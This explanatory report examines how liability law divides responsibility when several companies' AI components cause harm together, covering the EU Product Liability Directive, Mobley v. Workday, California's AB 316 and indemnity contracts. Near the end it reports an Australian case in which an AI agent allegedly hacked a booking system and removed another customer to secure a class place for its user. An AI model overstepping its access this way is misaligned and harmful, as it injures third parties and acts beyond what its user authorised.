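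The deflationary view is less convincing about prevention. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite work by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci that separates gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, which is the duty to prevent harm. The hiring platform has a gap in active responsibility if no contract or job description requires anyone to test how the two scores combine. The employer can close it by making its head of recruitment responsible for the tests and giving her the staff and access she needs to run them. Compensation alone would leave the gap open, because the next applicant with a long illness would face the same two penalties.

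## How liability law divides responsibility among suppliers and users

A victim does not always have to show how much each company contributed to her loss. Courts have long dealt with injuries that several parties caused together, and they often let the victim recover compensation first and leave the defendants to argue about their shares afterwards.

### Paying the victim before dividing the loss

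Liability can be fault-based or strict. Under fault liability, a defendant pays if it failed to take reasonable care and this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. The victim still has to prove the harm, its cause and, in product cases, that the product was defective.

When several parties are liable for the same harm, joint and several liability lets the victim recover the whole loss from any of them, though only once. Under proportionate liability, each party pays only its own share. A defendant that has paid more than its share can claim contribution from the others. An indemnity is a promise, usually in a contract, to cover someone else's loss, and it can override the shares a court would have set.

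Suppose a family buys a heating controller run by an AI agent. The controller's manufacturer obtained the agent from one company and a weather feed from another. The weather company switches from Fahrenheit to Celsius without telling anyone. On a mild day the feed reports 20, which the agent reads as 20°F (about −7°C), so the agent turns the heating to maximum. The controller has no safety cut-off, and the resulting fire causes €100,000 of damage. A court sets the manufacturer's share at 50%, the agent developer's at 30% and the weather company's at 20%, but the manufacturer is insolvent and uninsured.

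| Who bears the loss | Share | Joint and several liability | Proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (insolvent) | 50% | €0 | €0 |
| Agent's developer | 30% | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| Weather company | 20% | €40,000 | €20,000 |
| Family | None | €0 | €50,000 |

The joint column assumes that the two solvent companies split the missing €50,000 in proportion to their own shares, three to two. Without a rule requiring that split, how much each company bears depends on whom the family sues. If the weather company paid the full €100,000 and recovered only €30,000 from the agent's developer, it would bear €70,000 of a loss for which it was 20% responsible.

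Some places mix the two systems. In many Californian injury cases, defendants are jointly liable for financial losses but only proportionately liable for pain and distress. If €40,000 of the €100,000 were for distress, the family would recover all of the €60,000 financial loss and half of the €40,000, for a total of €80,000.

The main argument for joint liability is that companies can check their partners' finances and insist on insurance, while a family buying a heating controller cannot. That argument is weaker in a system of systems, where the weather company may not know that the controller exists. Proportionate liability protects such a company, but it leaves an innocent family with half the loss.

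With joint liability, poor failure attribution also does less harm to a victim's claim. The family has to show that each company it sues is liable, but its compensation does not depend on whether responsibility is split 50/30/20 or 40/40/20. Those percentages are judgements, since nobody can measure how much of a fire a missing cut-off caused.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a start date that a correction in May 2026 moved one day earlier.

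The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, and its recitals (explanatory notes) specify that this includes AI systems and software that customers use over the Internet. The recitals also treat the provider of an AI system, as defined in the AI Act, as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that puts such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and the original developers are not.

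The family could claim from the controller's manufacturer for a defect in any part that the manufacturer integrated or agreed to. It could also claim from the maker of a component whose defect made the controller defective. "Component" includes software and related services, which are digital services that a product needs for one of its functions. The recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system, and the weather feed is similar.

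This is in effect another way to draw a system boundary, based on what the Directive calls the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer doesn't consent to a connection just by making it technically possible or recommending a brand. If the family had bought the agent separately and connected it through an open interface, the manufacturer would not be liable for the agent's defects. The agent's developer could still be liable, because the agent is also a product.

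The manufacturer would still have to defend its own controller. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. Proving that the controller worked safely by itself would therefore not be enough if the manufacturer should have expected agents to send it extreme settings.

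Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software, updates or related services under their control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A product counts as under the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates for it. The weather company's switch to Celsius happened after the sale, but it would not excuse a manufacturer that had built the feed into its product.

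A component maker has its own defence if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to the manufacturer's instructions. The agent's developer might argue that the missing cut-off was the real defect. The argument seems weak here because a competent agent should have treated a sudden fall from mild to freezing as a possible error. It would be stronger for a developer whose model performed as described but was built into a badly designed product.

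Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge at the time. It could apply to emergent behaviour that no known test would reveal, but not to a confusion between temperature scales. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm from that behaviour, so this defence may not help AI suppliers much.

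### Evidence and several defendants

The family would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be hard without the companies' records. Once the family has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Under the recitals, this can include documents the defendant has to compile for the purpose. If a defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

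A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works, and the defendant can try to rebut the presumption. Under the recitals, courts should also presume a defect when a product lacks the logging that the law requires. A breach of the AI Act's record-keeping duties can therefore help a claimant establish a defect, at least where those duties are meant to protect against the kind of harm that occurred.

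The Directive's disclosure rules apply to the parties in the case and leave disclosure by outsiders to national law, so a family that sued only the manufacturer might not get the weather company's logs. This gives claimants a reason to sue every company in a composed system that might be liable.

The Directive makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. A company that has paid the victim can then seek recourse from the others under national law. No contract can limit what any of them owes the victim, and a company cannot reduce its liability by showing that an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed to the damage. Carelessness by the victim, such as failing to install a safety update, may reduce the company's liability.

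### Excluded harms and late countries

The Directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, but not property used exclusively for work or data used for professional purposes. It covers financial losses only if they result from one of these harms. Breaches of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves.

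The applicant whose illness counted against her twice therefore could not claim under the Directive just for being refused a job. If the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological illness, she could try, but she would have to persuade a court that hiring software which treats people unfairly lacks the expected "safety". If her original illness counts as a disability, she would do better to sue the employer under national discrimination law. Under EU equality law, once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

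She could also claim compensation under data protection law if the companies processed her data unlawfully. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, each company responsible for damage from the same processing is liable for all of the damage, and can later recover the others' shares from them.

The Directive's protection also depends on national law, because every EU country has to write it into its own law (transpose it) by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws and seven had taken initial steps. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

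Germany's parliament had scheduled a vote on modernising product liability law for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. A press release that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the Bundestag had passed the law. Austria is late, as its government had not yet put a bill before parliament when Januschewsky (2026) reported on the matter in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December.

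The delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. An injured Austrian would at first have to rely on older national law or sue the state for failing to transpose the Directive. Judges must interpret the older law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The finished national laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it with an exception for genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden also drafted easier tests for when proof is too difficult. These may conflict with the Directive, which generally forbids stricter or looser national rules. A supplier whose agents work across Europe could therefore face different results for the same failure.

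### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law can apply to a supplier without treating its software as a defective product. Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes his claim that Workday's AI recommendations discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over forty, said they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and employers had rejected them almost every time without an interview.

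US employment discrimination laws mainly bind employers, and Workday was not going to employ these applicants. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) explains that the court dismissed Mobley's original complaint but let him amend it. He then argued that Workday was an employment agency or, alternatively, an indirect employer or the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting him.

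In July 2024 the court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates for employers, but accepted the theory that it was the employers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional functions of rejecting and advancing candidates. The judge distinguished this from software that mechanically applies an employer's own criteria. Mobley received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which supported the inference that no person had made the decision.

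Labor and Employment Law Insights reports that in the same ruling, the court dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated intentionally and that it aided and abetted discrimination under California law. The claims that continued were for disparate impact, which means a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it.

On 16 May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. Workday had disputed that it "recommends" applicants and argued that the applicants' circumstances differed too much. The court found enough in common because the plaintiffs had alleged a unified policy of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*. Bloomberg Government's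 *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday can present evidence after discovery, when the parties exchange documents.

In June 2026 the judge recognised a second basis for suing vendors, direct liability under California's statute. By November Workday was asking her to block a class action. The court has not decided whether the tools discriminated. It has so far accepted the agent theory only as a plausible allegation, which the plaintiffs must still prove.

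If they do prove it, suppliers that take over part of a hiring decision would have reason to worry about liability, but suppliers further from the decision might not. An employer that lets a vendor reject applicants has delegated a hiring function to the vendor, but not obviously to the developer whose general-purpose model runs inside the vendor's product, particularly if the developer doesn't know about the employer.

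The double penalty would also test the theory, because each supplier could show that its own tool had only a small effect. Title VII, a federal statute, addresses this difficulty for discrimination by race, sex and some other characteristics. Claimants normally have to identify the particular practice that caused the disparity, but they may challenge an employer's decision process as one practice if they can show that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. Suppose two scores each slightly disadvantage women who took time off to raise children, and a language model blends the scores into a single note. The women could ask a court to assess the note, the scores and the recruiter's decision together.

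### What California's AB 316 rules out

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred one version of the defense that nobody controlled what an AI did. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant that developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The wording covers every company on the hiring platform that supplied or used an AI component.

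The law still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The screener's vendor could not argue that its screener had acted on its own, but it could still argue that the screener's small penalty caused no rejection by itself, that it could not have foreseen what the employer's assistant would do with the score, or that the employer was mostly at fault. A claimant must also have a valid legal claim, since the law removes a defence without creating a new right to compensation.

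The distinction was probably important, because a rule that stopped vendors from showing that someone else caused the harm would make them liable for their customers' mistakes. The California Legislature recorded late amendments in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the technology industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while unions supported it.

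AB 316 doesn't specify who pays when several companies' agents cause harm together. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, proposes that legislators choose among joint and several liability, shares based on fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible. She also calls for logging at every handoff and for identity standards that connect agents to developers, because a log is of little use to victims who can't tell whose agent it describes.

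The presumption would give victims an obvious defendant, and the orchestrator's developer can often see more of the task than anyone else. But it would be unfair to the developer where a customer chose the sub-agents and wrote the instructions. It would also not help on a platform without an orchestrator, such as the original hiring platform. Joint liability avoids both problems, although it can be harsh on a supplier with a small share of the responsibility.

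### Contracts that move the cost

Suppliers often agree on their final shares of liability before anything goes wrong. Without any special contract terms, the manufacturer in the heating fire example would pay the family €100,000, then recover €30,000 from the agent's developer and €20,000 from the weather company, if all three companies are solvent.

Now suppose the agent's developer is a large company whose standard terms cap its liability to the manufacturer at one year's fees, which are €10,000. The weather company is small and needed the manufacturer's business, so it agreed to indemnify the manufacturer for any claim involving its weather data. The manufacturer recovers €10,000 from the developer and the remaining €90,000 from the weather company, which therefore bears 90% of the cost with only a 20% share of responsibility. The weather company could try to recover some of this from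 the developer, since the cap applies only to claims by the manufacturer, but it might not be able to afford another lawsuit.

The family receives €100,000 either way. The Directive protects victims from such contracts but leaves suppliers largely free to bargain with one another. Its one specific rule on contractual recourse favours small companies by allowing a manufacturer to waive its claim against a micro or small enterprise that supplied defective software. The weather company would benefit only if the manufacturer agreed to such a waiver, but the contract in the example does the opposite.

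Shifting costs this way can also weaken prevention. The developer now has little financial reason to make its agent check sudden temperature changes, and the weather company cannot rewrite the agent. The indemnity also protects the manufacturer only up to the amount the weather company can pay. If the weather company had €40,000 and no insurance, the manufacturer would still lose €50,000.

Some indemnities are sensible. For example, a company that promises to cover losses from its own unannounced changes has a reason to announce them, and it can insure against a risk it understands. Reed Smith advises companies to check who is responsible for safety updates and whether they can get the information they would need to defend a claim. On the hiring platform, the employer should worry most about standard terms that make it indemnify the vendor for applicants' claims while denying it access to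 the scoring records.

Courts may refuse to enforce very unfair contract terms under national law, and there are further limits on shifting liability in discrimination cases. The US Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer liable under Title VII had no federal right to contribution from a union that shared responsibility. US courts have also refused to enforce some indemnities for discrimination, because companies might take their duty not to discriminate less seriously if they could pass on the whole cost. An employer could therefore fail to recover a Workday-style judgment from its vendor, even with a favourable contract.

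Customers may have to bear all of a financial loss themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses caused by an AI agent. The Product Liability Directive would not normally change that, because it does not cover purely financial losses. A client could still rely on contract law or financial regulation, depending on the country and the service.

### Should model developers be liable for more?

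Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argued that essential gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for the developers of the underlying models. The rules discussed so far make that plausible. A model developer may have no contract with the victim, may have capped its liability in its contract with the company that uses its model, and may not have been delegated a role that would make it an employer's agent. In the EU, it may be strictly liable if its defective model contributes to a fire, but not if the model contributes only to a discriminatory rejection.

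The European Commission had planned to fill part of this gap with its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022. The directive would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, and the Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new law. Von der Leyen's centrist allies in the European Parliament are divided over bringing the rules back, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

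Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new regulation to keep AI safe, but experts warn that existing law may not cover agents that go rogue. Congress is drafting bills.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a minor Australian incident that illustrates the choice between strict and fault liability. A man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. Under strict liability, the model's developer might have to pay even if it had trained the model carefully. Under fault liability, the removed customer would have to show that the developer, or perhaps the company that sold the agent, had failed to take a reasonable precaution. The user might also bear some responsibility,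 but probably not much if he asked only for a place.

Opponents of wider liability can point out that developers often cannot see how customers use their models. On the hiring platform, the employer chose to combine the two scores and could test the result at much lower cost than the model's developer. If the developer had to pay for the harm caused by every such design, it would probably raise prices for everyone or refuse to serve recruiters, including careful ones. Small developers would find liability insurance hardest to afford.

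*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that AI mostly fits traditional liability principles, so the law may need less change than reformers think. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch limits AI's distinctive problems to complex systems and systems that benefit third parties, and recommends targeted refinements. A developer that is liable for all the harm its system causes but cannot charge for all the benefits may supply too little. Composed systems are complex almost by definition, so even on Herbosch's view they are where the law is most likely to need adjusting. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) compares agents to traditional products, whose manufacturers are often strictly liable, so his position is not a defence of immunity.

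Supporters of liability expect it to start a "race to the top" in safety. Hyperdimensional's sceptical essay *How Should AI Liability Work?* compares them with earlier reformers of injury law and concedes that their argument has some merit. The argument is strongest where only the developer could have prevented the harm. A developer that replaces a hosted model without notice knows about the change when its customers do not, so it should be liable for failing to warn them. This liability is easier to justify than liability for every harmful use, and it would give the employer, once warned, a reason to test the new version.

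Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that for the most advanced models, liability after the event is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks. Liability could backfire, for example, because a developer that investigates a danger creates evidence that it knew about it, while one that never looks can plead ignorance. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or credible independent experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing risks properly.

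Very large harms strengthen her case. A developer worth €1 billion that causes €10 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the rest. Joint liability could pass the unpaid share to its customers and suppliers, but they might also be unable to pay. Compulsory insurance would help up to the policy limit, but victims can be protected from losses above that limit only through prevention.
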